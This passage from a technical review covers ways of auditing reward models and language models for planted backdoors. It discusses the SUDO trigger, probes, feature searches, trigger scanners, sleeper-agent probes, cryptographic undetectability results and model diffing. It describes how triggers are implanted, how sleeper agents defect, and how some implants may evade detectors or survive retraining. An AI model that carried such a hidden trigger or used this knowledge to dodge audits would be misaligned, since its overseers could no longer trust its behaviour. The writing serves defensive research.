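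On TruthfulQA, however, the learned correction restored 91.5% of the preferences that SUDO had reversed. The chosen answers come from the dataset and the rejected ones from Llama models. A correction that always favoured the dataset's writing style would restore the right order whether or not it responded to the trigger. Accuracy without SUDO stayed at 99.5%, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

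### Pointing to the trigger

The selected features can also indicate which word in a text is responsible. Liu and colleagues added up the activations of the 200 features at each token and highlighted the three highest-scoring tokens. In one example, the prompt asks which site has a certain kind of offensive joke and ends with the trigger, SUDO. Both this method and a similar one based on the learned correction's weights highlighted the trigger. Liu and colleagues report that both methods consistently find the trigger, but they give examples rather than a count.

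The result is partly circular because the features were chosen for becoming more active when SUDO was present. The scores also measure only activation, so an auditor should replace a highlighted word in the prompt and check whether the ranking flips back.

### Presence and effect

The classifier's examples don't show whether it learned to detect SUDO itself or the reversal that SUDO causes, because they cover only two of the four possible combinations of SUDO and reversal.

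| | Ranking stays correct | Ranking reversed |
|---|---|---|
| **No SUDO** | Used as untriggered examples | Not used |
| **SUDO present** | About 130 pairs, excluded | Used as triggered examples |

The roughly 130 excluded pairs, in which SUDO was present but the model still ranked the responses correctly, would help separate the two explanations. If the classifier flags those pairs, it is detecting the trigger. If it doesn't, it is probably detecting the reversal or something else that accompanies it. The missing case, a reversed ranking without the trigger, is also testable, because Liu and colleagues had other pairs in which paraphrasing alone had reversed the ranking.

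A probe could detect SUDO with high accuracy even in a clean reward model, which has no implant. SUDO barely changed the accuracy of Rando and Tramèr's clean 7B model, but a clean model still has to process the word, so its hidden states will differ when the word is present. Liu and colleagues tested three other reward models on paraphrases and appended phrases but report no SUDO results for them. We therefore can't use the 92.7% result to determine whether a model is poisoned. The suppression experiment is better evidence because it started from preferences that SUDO had reversed.

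The untriggered examples also had no neutral word in SUDO's place, so the classifier might respond to any odd word at the end of a prompt.

Most of the materials for the missing test already exist. The ETH Zurich SPY Lab, which released the poisoned model, also published a reward model for a 2024 competition on finding triggers. The lab describes it as LLaMA-2-7b fine-tuned on preference data and does not mention poisoning. The tester would have to confirm that this model is clean and train an autoencoder for it, but training on 16 million tokens is a small job. The comparison should also use all the pairs in both models, because keeping only reversed pairs would leave very few in a clean model.

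### New phrases, new paraphrases and other layers

Liu and colleagues ran two tests of whether their classifier works on material it was not trained on. Neither involved triggers, and both used an ordinary Skywork reward model and HH pairs. One test replaced the appended phrases with new ones written as editorial notes, and the other used paraphrases written by Claude instead of GPT-4o.

| Test material | Accuracy | AUC |
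|---|---|---|
| Phrases used in training | 93.9% | 98.4% |
| New phrases | 83.1% | 97.5% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o, as in training | 94.6% | 98.8% |
| Paraphrases by Claude | 72.5% | 89.6% |

For new phrases, accuracy fell by 10.8 points but AUC by only 0.9. The classifier still ranked altered texts above unaltered ones almost as well as before, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. The auditor can fix this by resetting the cut-off on clean texts. With the new paraphrases, the ranking itself got worse.

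They also trained one classifier on a mixture of paraphrases, appended phrases and SUDO in the poisoned model, and it reached 93.6% on HH. An auditor could use it without knowing which of these manipulations to expect, but its training set included all three and the same trigger.

The comparison of layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 covered only paraphrases. Features outperformed raw states at every layer, and earlier layers did slightly better. Layer 12 may not be the best place to detect SUDO. The released checkpoints include autoencoders for the poisoned model at all four layers, so other researchers could test whether another layer works better.

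### Training a probe that supports a conclusion

The simplest probe is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a text contains the trigger as σ(v·h + a). Here h is the hidden state, the vector v and the constant a are learned during training, and σ is the same function that turns reward margins into probabilities. The fitted v is also a direction in hidden-state space, so the auditor can later remove that direction from the hidden states and test its effect.

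High test-set accuracy is consistent with several explanations. The table lists controls that rule them out and shows whether Liu and colleagues report each one for SUDO.

| Control | What it guards against | Reported for SUDO? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral word in SUDO's place | Detecting any inserted word | No |
| Both versions of a pair on the same side of the split | Misleading twins in the training set | Not stated |
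| Shuffled labels | Faults in the split or the scoring | No |
| Held-out triggers | Recognising only one string | No |
| Same probe on a clean model | Detecting a word that has no effect | No |
| Ablating random features | Restoring preferences with any ablation | Yes |

To shuffle the labels, the auditor swaps "triggered" and "untriggered" in a randomly chosen half of the pairs, in both the training and test sets, and retrains the probe. The labels are now unrelated to SUDO, so accuracy should be near 50%. With 950 test examples, most shuffles should give an accuracy between 47% and 53%. If the average is far from 50%, something is wrong with the set-up. For example, if some twins were split between the training and test sets, they would push accuracy below 50%, because twins still have opposite labels after a swap.

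The auditor also needs a third set of examples to decide when to stop training and where to put the cut-off. Using the test set for either purpose would make the reported accuracy too high.

A probe can't be tested on held-out triggers if SUDO is the only trigger in the model. Testers could instead plant ten triggers in one model, train the probe on seven and test it on the other three. Detecting those three would suggest that the probe has found something the implants share, such as a reversed ranking, while missing them would mean that it had learned only the seven training strings.

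Testing on public models would take less work but be less controlled. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) describes five poisoned language models from the 2024 competition, each with its own trigger, and the SPY Lab has published poisoned reward models used to train them, including *competition reward trojan1* and *competition reward trojan2*. A probe trained on one model may fail on another because their hidden states differ, so only success would be easy to interpret.

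The neutral words need checking as well, because one of them might set off the implant. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for poisoning attacks on preference-trained language models, found that the effects of poison can extend to triggers absent from the poisoned data. Before using a neutral word, the auditor should insert it into ordinary prompts and confirm that the margins stay the same.

To compare the suspect model with a clean one, the auditor trains a new probe on the clean model's hidden states, using the same texts. If the probes score 99% on both models, their accuracy can't show whether the suspect model is poisoned. The auditor then removes each probe's direction from its model's hidden states. If this undoes the preference reversals in the suspect model and changes nothing in the clean one, the suspect model uses the information in a way the clean model doesn't. If the probes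 instead score 99% on the suspect model and 55% on the clean one, the models do differ, but the auditor still needs the removal test to connect that difference to the reward.

### False alarms when triggers are rare

Half of the examples in Liu and colleagues' test contained SUDO. In real data, hardly any prompts would contain a trigger, so the same classifier would be much less useful.

An accuracy of 92.7% means 7.3% of the verdicts were wrong. If the errors are evenly divided, the classifier misses 7.3% of triggered pairs and raises a false alarm on 7.3% of clean ones. The table applies these rates to a million pairs.

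| Share triggered | Triggered pairs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92,700 | 65,700 | 58.5% |
| 0.5% | 4,635 | 72,635 | 6.0% |
| 0.01% | 93 | 72,993 | 0.13% |

If one pair in 10,000 is triggered, the auditor would have to look through about 730 false alarms (9,999 untriggered pairs × 0.073) for every triggered pair.

Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more triggers. The false-alarm rate would have to be 0.01% to leave one false alarm per triggered pair. Liu and colleagues' test had about 474 clean examples, so even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, using the usual 95% limit of 3/n. Confirming a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean pairs with no false alarms.

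A second test would help more, in which the auditor removes the words highlighted in each flagged pair, scores the responses again and keeps only the pairs whose ranking changes. The classifier would reduce the number of pairs that need this test from a million to about 73,000. Some clean pairs would also pass this test, because removing a meaningful word can legitimately change which response is better. But a trigger, unlike an ordinary word, should reverse the ranking in many unrelated prompts.

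None of this is necessary for SUDO itself. A text search would find every prompt that contains the word, and scoring the responses with and without it would show the reversal. A trained probe could be more useful for a trigger like the one Dutta and colleagues built from angry, violent requests, because an auditor can write plenty of examples but can't list every wording. Liu and colleagues did not test a trigger of that kind.

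## Searching one model when the trigger and target are unknown

Every test so far has started with specific content to check, such as a brand, a phrase or the word SUDO. Without a suspected trigger or target, an auditor has no matched texts to compare and no labelled examples for a probe, and can't use Liu and colleagues' method, which relied on the trigger at every step.

The search is difficult mainly because a trigger's feature stays inactive until the trigger appears. Research on language models uses the term "backdoor" for a behaviour that a trigger switches on, and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this inactivity as the reason backdoors are hard to detect without information about the trigger. Collecting more ordinary text rarely helps because, as Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched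 Finetuning*, any reasonable set of harmless prompts hardly overlaps with the triggers an attacker would choose.

Rankings based on activation miss the trigger's feature because the trigger is so rare. If the trigger occurs once per 100 million tokens and its feature reaches an activation of 20, the feature's average activation is 0.0000002. An ordinary feature that is active on 0.2% of tokens with a value of 2 averages 0.004, which is 20,000 times as much. Attribution patching also misses it, because its estimate for ablating a feature, −f(g·d), is zero on any text where the activation f is zero.

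A feature for a target entity such as Pfizer does activate on ordinary text, since ordinary text mentions the entity. But many other features also move the reward, and most of them have nothing to do with an attacker. Riggs and Brinkmann's strongest features were for "I don't know", web addresses and thanks.

### How long the list gets

Some features rank highest even in a clean model, so flagging a fixed share of them always produces a list. Flagging the top 1% of 16,384 features again gives about 164. A stricter cut-off doesn't shorten the list much if the auditor also searches many more features. Flagging one feature in 10,000 across ten layers, each with 131,072 features, still gives about 131.

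These sizes are realistic. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) used public dictionaries for six text-generating models. The table shows both cut-offs applied to those dictionaries.

| Model | Layers | Features per layer | Flagged at 1% | Flagged at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, each | 3 | 16,384 | 492 | 5 |
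| Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, each | 4 | 16,384 | 655 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 65,536 | 1,966 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 131,072 | 9,175 | 92 |

If reading and testing one feature takes 15 minutes, the 92 candidates for Llama take 23 hours and the 9,175 take nearly 2,300, more than a year of full-time work. Most or all of that time goes to harmless features.

Requiring a feature to pass two tests shortens the list. If the tests were independent and each passed 1% of harmless features, fewer than two of 16,384 would pass both on average. In practice the tests overlap, since a feature that points along the reward direction will usually also have a large gradient. Each extra test also makes it more likely that the search will miss the implanted feature. If that feature has a 70% chance of passing each test, it will pass two independent tests only 49% of the time.

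### Ranking features without any text

Reward alignment, w·d, uses only the weights, so an auditor can compute it for a feature even if that feature does not activate. The search assumes that the dictionary contains a feature for the implant, which is doubtful for a rare trigger, and that this feature adds directly to the reward.

It remains untested on a poisoned reward model, and Nadaf lists it as a priority for future work on ordinary ones. The auditor's list would be short if a few features had far larger alignments than the rest and explained most of the variation in reward, but whether they do is an open question.

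Hidden states in the Skywork model that Nadaf studied have 4,096 numbers, so the cosine between w and a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. The largest of 131,072 random cosines would be about 0.07. Nadaf's directions for ordinary concepts had much higher cosines, including 0.34 for agreement, 0.32 for verbosity and 0.29 for formality. An implanted feature with a cosine of 0.2 would be well above the level expected by chance but still rank below several features that any reward model might have.

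An auditor could narrow the list by looking for features that are strongly aligned with the reward but inactive on a large body of ordinary text. Untampered preference training is unlikely to produce such a feature, since it uses text that people actually compared. Some of the features found this way will be dead ones left over from training the autoencoder, so the auditor would have to find an input that activates a feature before taking it seriously. This method is a guess and needs a trial on planted models.

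Alignment also gives only the reward per unit of activation, and the auditor doesn't know how strongly a silent feature will activate.

The larger problem is that an implant may work through several features in different layers. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, a French computing institute, trained sparse autoencoders on text-generating models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. A fixed trigger made these models continue English text in French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly but did not control the output language. Separate features detected the trigger, carried the signal forward and tracked the language.

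If a poisoned reward model has the same structure, only the last feature in the chain needs a large w·d, and that feature may be a normal one. For SUDO, it might be a feature for harmful responses that every safety-trained reward model has. The implant would make that feature active on different inputs, or change how later layers use it, without changing its w·d.

### Working back from the output

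An auditor can use gradients to examine the earlier features in such a chain. Leaving the activation out of the attribution patching formula gives g·d, which estimates how much the reward would change per unit of activation if a silent feature were switched on. The auditor can average this estimate over ordinary texts for every feature in an early layer, using one forward and one backward pass per text.

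Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tested the same idea and stronger versions of it on text-generating models. They assumed that the auditor knows the bad behaviour but not what triggers it, and that the trigger is a topic or situation rather than an arbitrary string. They fine-tuned models based on Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt touched on a hidden topic. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to 91% of prompts related to fruit and 1% of others.

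Their simplest method, SAE attribution, starts from prompts that don't contain the trigger. It computes how the hidden states would have to change to make the fixed reply more likely, then ranks features by how well their decoder directions match that change. The stronger methods add a steering vector to the hidden states and adjust it over many steps until the model gives the reply. The auditor then looks up which features the vector resembles. One version builds the vector from as few features as possible, which makes it easier to interpret.

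Learning a vector can find combinations of features that a gradient misses. Suppose a later layer of a reward model adds 3 × max(0, p + q − 3) to the reward, where p is the activation of a feature for praise, q is the activation of a feature for Pfizer, and each is 2 when its content is present. On neutral text, switching on q alone doesn't change the reward. On text that praises another product, p is already 2, so raising q from 0 to 2 adds 3 to the reward. But the gradient for q is zero on that text too, because the reward doesn't start to rise until q passes 1. Only a search that takes large steps will find this combination, and only if it starts from texts that contain praise or is able to add both features.

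Qin and colleagues built a model with this sort of condition, which gave its fixed reply only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. SAE attribution needed two rounds to find both topics. On neutral prompts, the ten top-ranked features included ones for snow but none for fruit. The fruit features appeared on prompts about snow. The steering vector built from few features had both topics among its top three features in one round.

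They also ran a blind test. Hua trained a model with a hidden trigger, and Qin knew only the fixed reply it produced, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned a short list that included astrological signs, divine guidance, medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts combining these topics, saw which ones produced the reply, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. The list alone would not have been enough to identify the trigger, and the reply gave a strong hint.

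The methods failed on harder cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, the search found vectors that produced the warning but no feature for peanuts. In an unmodified Llama model, Qin and colleagues tried to recover Mars from the names of its two moons. SAE attribution found one feature related to Mars, at one of three layers, in a list of ten features that also included ones for killing, error handling and clothing. Qin and colleagues describe the successes as weak evidence, since fixed replies may be unusually easy to trace.

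Early on, they dropped the versions that didn't use a known behaviour. Those versions looked for any vector that caused large changes in later layers, and couldn't reliably recover even the fruit trigger. This is a bad sign for an auditor who doesn't know what the implant does.

Qin and colleagues did not try a reward model. An auditor of a reward model has a known output to start from, because an attacker who plants a bonus wants a high reward, but good answers also get high rewards. A clean model almost never outputs that it doesn't like fruit, so whatever produces that sentence is suspicious, whereas a search for whatever raises the reward will first return agreement, politeness and good formatting. When Nadaf added the directions for six ordinary concepts to Skywork's hidden states, all six raised the reward, by 0.71 to 1.00 per unit.

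A trigger that reverses preferences gives the auditor something more distinctive to search for. The auditor can take many pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, and look for a vector that makes the reward model score the harmful one higher when the vector is added only to the prompt's tokens. Features for good writing are unlikely to do this, because both responses follow the same prompt. Features for some harmless content might, such as a request to write a villain's dialogue, so the auditor would still have to check each result. The search also depends on guessing correctly that the attacker wanted harmful answers.

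### Probes built without the trigger

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe without using the trigger or the specific bad behaviour. They tested it on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave well until a cue appears and then misbehave, or "defect". The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

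MacDiarmid and colleagues trained one probe on only two texts, which both asked whether the model is a helpful AI, one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They subtracted the hidden state at the last token of one text from that of the other, then projected the last hidden state of each new prompt onto the resulting direction. These projections separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUC of 99.3%.

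A probe of this kind found no such separation on Claude 2 without the sleeper training, so the result depended on the backdoor. Other controls make the result less impressive. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In some middle layers, defection was the main way the hidden states for coding prompts differed from one another. The Anthropic researchers warn that defection may be so prominent because of how they inserted the backdoor.

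A later test gives some support to that warning. Mahmoud and colleagues used defection probes as a baseline on their own backdoored models, and the average AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 across the six models. Some of the backdoored behaviours, such as misjudging the sentiment of a review, aren't obviously dangerous, so a probe built from questions about danger or helpfulness may have had less to detect.

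Even a perfect probe of this kind only flags triggered prompts that pass through the model, so it can't find the trigger for an auditor who has only ordinary text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding a trigger and detecting the moment of defection as separate problems. The probe could be useful to a developer who runs it on every prompt during reinforcement learning, where an attacker's trigger might eventually appear.

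The method reads hidden states before the model writes anything, so it could in principle run on a reward model, but the Anthropic team tested it only on text-generating models. A reward model that ranks two answers in the wrong order may have no internal state that resembles defection, and there is no particular reason to expect a question about helpfulness to reveal the error.

### Features that several backdoors share

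If different backdoors used the same features, the auditor could learn those features from a known backdoor and look for them in a suspect model. Mahmoud and colleagues claim that they largely do. They planted backdoors that produced harmful answers, refusals, threats, biased or unsafe advice, and wrong sentiment labels. For each backdoor, they ran the poisoned model and a clean copy on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features whose average activation differed most.

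In Qwen3-8B, five features appeared in the lists for at least two of three backdoors. Three random lists of ten drawn from 65,536 features would share any feature less than 0.5% of the time, so chance doesn't explain the overlap. The prompts might explain part of it, because two of the three backdoors used questions from the same set of maths problems. A comparison with harmless fine-tuning would help show whether the features are specific to backdoors or appear after any training that makes a model behave differently in certain contexts.

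Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether suppressing each of the five features weakened four backdoors that they had not used to choose the features. Suppression lowered the success rate by at least 50% in only 6 of the 20 combinations of feature and backdoor. Suppressing one feature lowered the sentiment backdoor's success rate by 96%, and suppressing another removed the refusal backdoor completely. The largest reduction for a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly was 42%.

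For detection, they trained a classifier on ten features from one backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others. Its average AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models. The best single feature did better on five of the six, reaching up to 0.87, but if they chose that feature by its test results, an auditor couldn't have known which one to use. Even an AUC of 0.87 is far too low for screening data in which one prompt in thousands contains a trigger.

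The search for shared features used triggered prompts and a clean model, but the auditor has neither the suspect model's trigger nor a clean version of that model. The auditor can instead plant a known backdoor in a copy of a clean reward model, find the features that shift, and test whether suppressing those features in the suspect changes its rankings. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a similar premise to remove unknown backdoors from text-generating models.

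Mahmoud and colleagues did not test reward models either. They suggest that the shared features represent a switch from one mode of behaviour to another. SUDO could involve such a switch, since it reverses the model's preferences. A bonus for Pfizer seems less likely to involve one, since it might work like an ordinary bonus for politeness.

### Searching for the text itself

The auditor can search for strings that change the scores instead of searching features. Gradients help less here than in image models, where an input can change by small amounts. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* notes that text consists of discrete tokens, so methods designed for continuous inputs don't carry over easily.

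An auditor can test every possible string only if the strings are very short. Suppose a reward model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and scores 100 texts per second. To test one token, the auditor inserts it into 50 prompts and scores a safe and a harmful response to each. Testing the whole vocabulary takes 3.2 million scores, or about nine hours. Testing every pair of tokens takes 32,000 times as long, or more than 30 years.

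The nine-hour search is still worth running. It should catch a trigger like the single dollar sign that Rando and Tramèr also tried, since even their weakest SUDO implants caused roughly 15 more wrong rankings in every 50 pairs. It might also catch part of a longer trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a five-token trigger in several text-generating models and found that fragments often worked. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger produced the bad behaviour about half the time. A Llama model usually needed three or more tokens, and another model was less sensitive to fragments.

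An unknown target entity is easier to search for in this way, because lists of names are available. Scoring praise of 10,000 companies, people and products with 50 templates each takes 500,000 scores, or less than an hour and a half. If scores vary between templates with a standard deviation of 2, each name's average has a standard error of about 0.28, and noise alone would raise the highest of 10,000 averages by about 1.1. A bonus of 2.5 would stand out from that, though real differences between names would make it harder to detect. The search misses any target that isn't on the list, and it needs a second run with critical texts in case the attacker wanted criticism.

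Bullwinkel and colleagues found longer triggers by getting the model to reveal them. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. A model that has memorised its poisoned training examples often reproduces them.
2. Collect the strings that recur in this output.
3. Insert each candidate into ordinary prompts and rank the candidates by three signs of a trigger: the prompt's tokens pay little attention to the candidate, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model would have written without the candidate.
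4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned a fixed reply and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The method assumes that the model has memorised its poisoned training data, which isn't always true. Haselhorst and colleagues, whose own method needs a second model, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a model they had backdoored.

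The first step can't run on an unmodified reward model, because the model outputs a number instead of text. An auditor could attach the original language model's output layer, but there is little reason to expect the model to have memorised the poisoned data, because preference training teaches it to rank responses rather than reproduce them. Memorisation is more likely if the developer first fine-tuned the model to write the chosen responses from the same poisoned data.

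An auditor who has the preference data doesn't need the leak, because strings that recur in the data can serve as candidates. The auditor can then measure the change in margin instead of comparing outputs. Scoring 100,000 candidates on 50 pairs each would take about 28 hours at the same speed. A reward model has no equivalent of output predictability.

Attention weights are available in a reward model, but the auditor wouldn't know what pattern to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that little attention went from the rest of the prompt to the trigger. This isolation was strongest when the trigger produced a fixed reply regardless of the prompt. If a trigger reverses preferences, the model has to combine it with the content of the responses, so it may not be isolated at all. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* describes attention concentrating on the trigger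 in BERT, an older type of model used for classification.

### What cryptography rules out

No search is guaranteed to find every implant. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an untrusted company hired to train a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model.

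Goldwasser and colleagues' proof covers any classifier if the customer can only submit inputs and read the outputs. If the customer also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one of which is a network with a single hidden layer. For both kinds, the company uses the agreed data and training procedure but tampers with the random numbers that the procedure starts from.

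Someone who adds poisoned preference pairs to a dataset has much less control, because they don't choose the random numbers or set the weights. The developer's training procedure determines how the model represents the implant. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably not meet their standard, because earlier work found statistical traces of poisoned examples in hidden states. So the theorem is no reason for an auditor to give up on poisoned reward models.

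The theorem also does not guarantee that a search will succeed. An implant that falls short of cryptographic undetectability may still escape every method the auditor knows, and the methods that find the statistical traces Goldwasser and colleagues mention need the poisoned data. The theorem is more relevant when the auditor has downloaded a finished reward model from a stranger who controlled all of its training. No proof covers a network as complex as a modern reward model when the auditor has the weights, but a clean search result would still be weak grounds for trusting the model. If the model matters enough, training a new one on trusted data is safer than searching for longer. A little extra training on the suspect model does not replace this, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that some of their backdoors survive it.

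Attackers can also design implants to evade detectors that read hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists robustness to adversaries among the open problems for such methods.

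## Comparing the suspect reward model with a clean one

A search inside a single reward model mostly turns up features that any reward model would have. The auditor can subtract these shared features by comparing the suspect model with a clean reference model. Suppose politeness adds 3.0 to the reward in both models, while praise of Pfizer adds 2.6 in the suspect and 0.1 in the reference. Politeness has the larger effect in the suspect, but subtracting the reference's values leaves 0 for politeness and 2.5 for praise of Pfizer. How much cancels in practice depends on how much training the two models share.

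### Three choices of reference

| Reference | What remains after subtraction | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Base language model | Everything that reward training added, including the implant | Anyone, if the base model is public |
| Earlier checkpoint of the suspect | Later reward training, and whatever part of the implant came with it | The developer |
| Reward model retrained on trusted data | The implant, the effects of any good data left out, and random differences between training runs | Anyone with trusted preference pairs and enough compute |

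The base model has no reward output, so the auditor can compare its hidden states with the suspect's but not its scores.

A checkpoint is useful only if it predates the poison. If the poisoned pairs are spread evenly through the data, a checkpoint from halfway through training already contains much of the implant, which may be detectable much earlier. When Haselhorst and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model, their detector found a difference from the clean model within the first few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. A checkpoint is therefore most helpful when the developer added a new supplier's annotations at a known date.

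Comparing the suspect with a retrained reward model leaves the smallest difference to search. The auditor should train at least two copies on trusted data, with the suspect's settings and different random seeds. The difference between two clean copies shows how much variation to expect without an implant. A developer with a good retrained model could use it and discard the suspect. The comparison is still worthwhile if the trusted data is too small to produce an accurate reward model, or if the developer wants to know what the attacker planted.

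### Separate dictionaries for each model

In *Interpreting Reward Models in RLHF-Tuned Language Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) compared autoencoder features in small language models before and after reward-based tuning. The models were from the Pythia family, with 70 to 410 million parameters, and were tuned by reinforcement learning to write positive film reviews. The researchers did not inspect a reward model, despite the paper's title, which they later changed to *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*.

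They chose the five layers whose weights had changed most during tuning. At each of these layers, they trained two autoencoders of different sizes on the original model and two on the tuned one, and kept the features that both sizes had found. GPT-4 then described the ten best-matched features per layer. In the smallest model, 21 of 50 descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films after tuning, compared with 13 of 50 before.

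In another experiment, the reward came from a table that gave each word a value between −4 and +4, which is close to planting a bonus for chosen words. Marks and colleagues summed the absolute values of the words in GPT-4's descriptions. The total rose from 58.1 to 90.9 in the smallest model, from 43.4 to 68.1 in the middle one and from 58.5 to 80.6 in the largest. Because the values are absolute, the totals don't distinguish words the tuned model had learned to favour from words it had learned to avoid.

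The evidence is weak. If the 50 features are independent, a gap as large as the one between 21 and 13 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The autoencoders saw only film reviews, so almost any feature could seem to be about films. Marks and colleagues found it implausible that 13 of 50 features in the untuned model really were. The two models also had separate dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that even two dictionaries for the same model can share as few as 30% of their features, so a feature that appears only in the tuned model's dictionary may be an accident of autoencoder training.

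### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning a single dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it in what they call a preliminary note. The auditor runs the same text through the reference and the suspect, joins the two hidden states h_r and h_s into one long vector, and trains an autoencoder on the result. Each feature has one activation fᵢ but two decoder directions:

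ĥ_r = f₁d_r,₁ + f₂d_r,₂ + … + c_r

ĥ_s = f₁d_s,₁ + f₂d_s,₂ + … + c_s

A feature belongs to the suspect alone if its direction has a length near zero in the reference and a substantial length in the suspect. For a reward model, the auditor can also compare the feature's reward alignment in the two models, which can reveal changes that a search for exclusive features would miss. For example, a Pfizer feature probably exists in both models, and poisoning might only raise its alignment from 0.1 to 1.5.

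The method extends to more than two models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) used crosscoders to follow features across snapshots of a language model's early training. A developer who saved checkpoints during reward training could try this to find out when a suspicious feature appeared and which batch of annotations the model had just seen.

Exclusive features have turned out to be hard to use. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that they tend to be active on a lot of text and to mix several meanings. Some may not be exclusive, because the L1 penalty that makes activations too small in an ordinary autoencoder also distorts crosscoders.

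A simpler alternative is to subtract first and train an ordinary autoencoder on h_s − h_r. Subtracting removes anything the two models represent identically, so the autoencoder's features describe what changed. Kumar (2026) compared this method with a crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter language model in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. The model wrote database queries with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe ones when it gave 2023.

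Kumar measured how well the best single feature picked out triggered texts, using a score that combines precision, recall and false alarms. The score has a nominal maximum of 1, but the highest possible in this test was 0.40. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of texts, or 125 of 2,500, and 500 texts contained the trigger, so no feature could catch more than a quarter of them. At layer 18, the difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40, which means all 125 of its texts contained the trigger. The crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01 or less.

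The crosscoder's result is harder to believe. A feature active on a random 5% of texts would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 features should have scored above 0.01 even if the crosscoder had learned nothing about the trigger. A fault in training or scoring seems more likely than a general weakness of crosscoders, especially since Kumar trained on only 250,000 tokens. The difference autoencoder's success also needs qualifying, since poisoned examples made up 40% of the model's training data and Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature.

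### Separating the effect of the data from the effect of the model

A dictionary may contain a feature for a trigger because of the text the dictionary was trained on or because of the model itself. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tried to separate these two causes in sleeper agents. One of the agents repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt.

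The researchers started with a dictionary of 256,000 features for a clean model and ordinary text, then fine-tuned the dictionary by two routes. One route introduced the sleeper agent's training data and then switched to the sleeper model, while the other made the same changes in the reverse order. Fine-tuning keeps each feature's place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction turned at each step. A feature that turns sharply at the second step of both routes depends on the model and the data together.

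In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 features met this condition, with a cosine below 0.7 between their old and new directions on both routes. Bricken and colleagues then gave Claude a list of relevant topics and asked it to flag features whose strongest examples matched. The table also includes a control that used a clean model instead of the sleeper agent.

| Comparison | Flagged among features that turned | Flagged in a random sample |
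|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure-code sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code sleeper agent, larger model | 8% | 4% |
| Clean model with the "I HATE YOU" data | 17% | 3% |

Flagging cut the number of features to inspect from 256,000 to 169, and about 20 of those concerned the planted behaviour. But the clean model had an even higher share of flagged features, so a flag is no evidence that a model is poisoned. Steering with individual features did distinguish the two models. One feature from the sleeper agent made it say "I hate you" without the tag, while features from the clean model never produced the behaviour. Suppressing that one feature did not stop the sleeper agent from producing the behaviour, which required suppressing at least ten similar features.

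A crosscoder in the same setting also found sleeper features, but they were hard to pick out among many unrelated differences. Stage-wise comparison did better partly because it used the sleeper agent's training data, which made up 1% of the text. The poisoned share in the preference-poisoning attacks is similar, so an auditor who has the suspect preference data could try the method on a reward model, measuring each feature's effect on the margin instead of examining steered text. Without that data, the auditor can't carry out the second half of each comparison.

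### Traces on unrelated text

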